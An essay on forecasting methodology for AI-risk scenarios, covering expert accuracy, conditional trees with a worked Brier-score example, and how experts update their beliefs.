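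Some people who take AI risk seriously argue that detailed scenarios go beyond what anyone can know. They agree that AI will be important and that AGI may be close, but they think the big predictions that came true were ones many attentive people had made, while the details of particular stories didn't match what happened. Others think detailed forecasting takes time away from meeting officials and preparing plans for a sudden change in political will.

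How well anyone can predict the future depends on the question. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them looking 25 years ahead. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where expertise didn't help. So the complaint that AI scenarios include details nobody can know is probably right about some details and wrong about others. For example, how much computing power companies will have in three years may be fairly predictable, but what two presidents will say to each other on the telephone is not.

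The defence also depends on readers understanding that a scenario is one sample from a range of possible futures, and one sample can't show how wide that range is. The futurist Jamais Cascio finds that some audiences mistake an example for the "real prediction" however carefully he introduces it. If he stresses his uncertainty, others conclude that he doesn't know what he is talking about. He prefers to present several scenarios, but then audiences focus on the ones they like.

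There is little direct evidence of how AI scenarios affect readers' beliefs. JD Vance, the American vice president, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show that his expectations changed or became more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to ask readers how likely they think specific events are, before and after reading, and then wait to see whether the events happen.

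Scenario authors could publish their probabilities for the main events, have a computer pick several futures at random according to those probabilities, and write up the results. Readers would then see how much the futures differ, and the authors couldn't choose only the most dramatic ones. This would be a lot of work, and readers might still remember only their favourite.

### Turning a story into questions

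An easier improvement is to pick out the claims that matter in a story and give each one a probability and a date. CFG has done part of this by defining its nine conditions. For instance, it counts a "multilateral AI safety agreement" only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on the development of AI models above some threshold. Adding "by the end of 2028" would bring this close to a question that forecasters can answer. Precise definitions also make mistakes easier to spot. For example, CFG defines a "narrow" American lead over China as less than a year in one place and as at least a year in another.

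A scenario raises more questions than anyone has time to answer, and most of the answers wouldn't change anybody's mind about the main issue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *conditional trees* are a method for finding the questions whose answers would. An interviewer starts with an outcome, such as human extinction caused by AI, and asks an expert which earlier event would most change their estimate of its probability. The expert then estimates that probability both if the event happens and if it doesn't. Each case becomes a branch, and the interviewer can ask what would matter next on it.

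Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a disaster with more than a million deaths by 2040, and suggests two questions about 2028.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance of the event | Chance of disaster if it happens | Chance of disaster if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries adopt CFG's safety agreement | 20% | 6% | 11% |
| AI makes AI research three times as fast | 50% | 15% | 5% |

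Both rows average out to 10%, as they should. One simple measure of a question's value is the average squared change in the estimate, which is also how much the answer should improve the forecaster's expected Brier score:

agreement: 0.2 × (0.06 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.11 − 0.10)² = 0.0004

faster research: 0.5 × (0.15 − 0.10)² + 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.0025.

The question about research is worth about six times as much, although the agreement might make a better chapter in a story.

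The institute tried the method in 2024. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the trees were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

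This shows that structured interviews can find questions that forecasters *expect* to be informative, but not yet that the answers will make anyone's forecast more accurate. The group was also small, with only eight people, and nobody can check the extinction forecasts in time for that to be useful.

People may also change their minds less than they say they will. According to LeCompte, when Tetlock's experts turned out to be wrong, hedgehogs changed their beliefs only 19% as much as Bayes' rule required, and foxes 59% as much. If the expert in the example were equally stubborn, the news that AI had tripled the speed of research would raise their estimate from 10% to about 11% if they were a hedgehog or 13% if they were a fox, rather than the 15% they said they would reach.

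Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate in advance how much each will change its views depending on what happens. The schools would stake their reputations on these promises, and public scorecards would show who keeps them. The *AI 2027* team and its critics could do this with a few dated events from the story. Each side would write down how much it would change its view if an event happened on time, and how much if it didn't.
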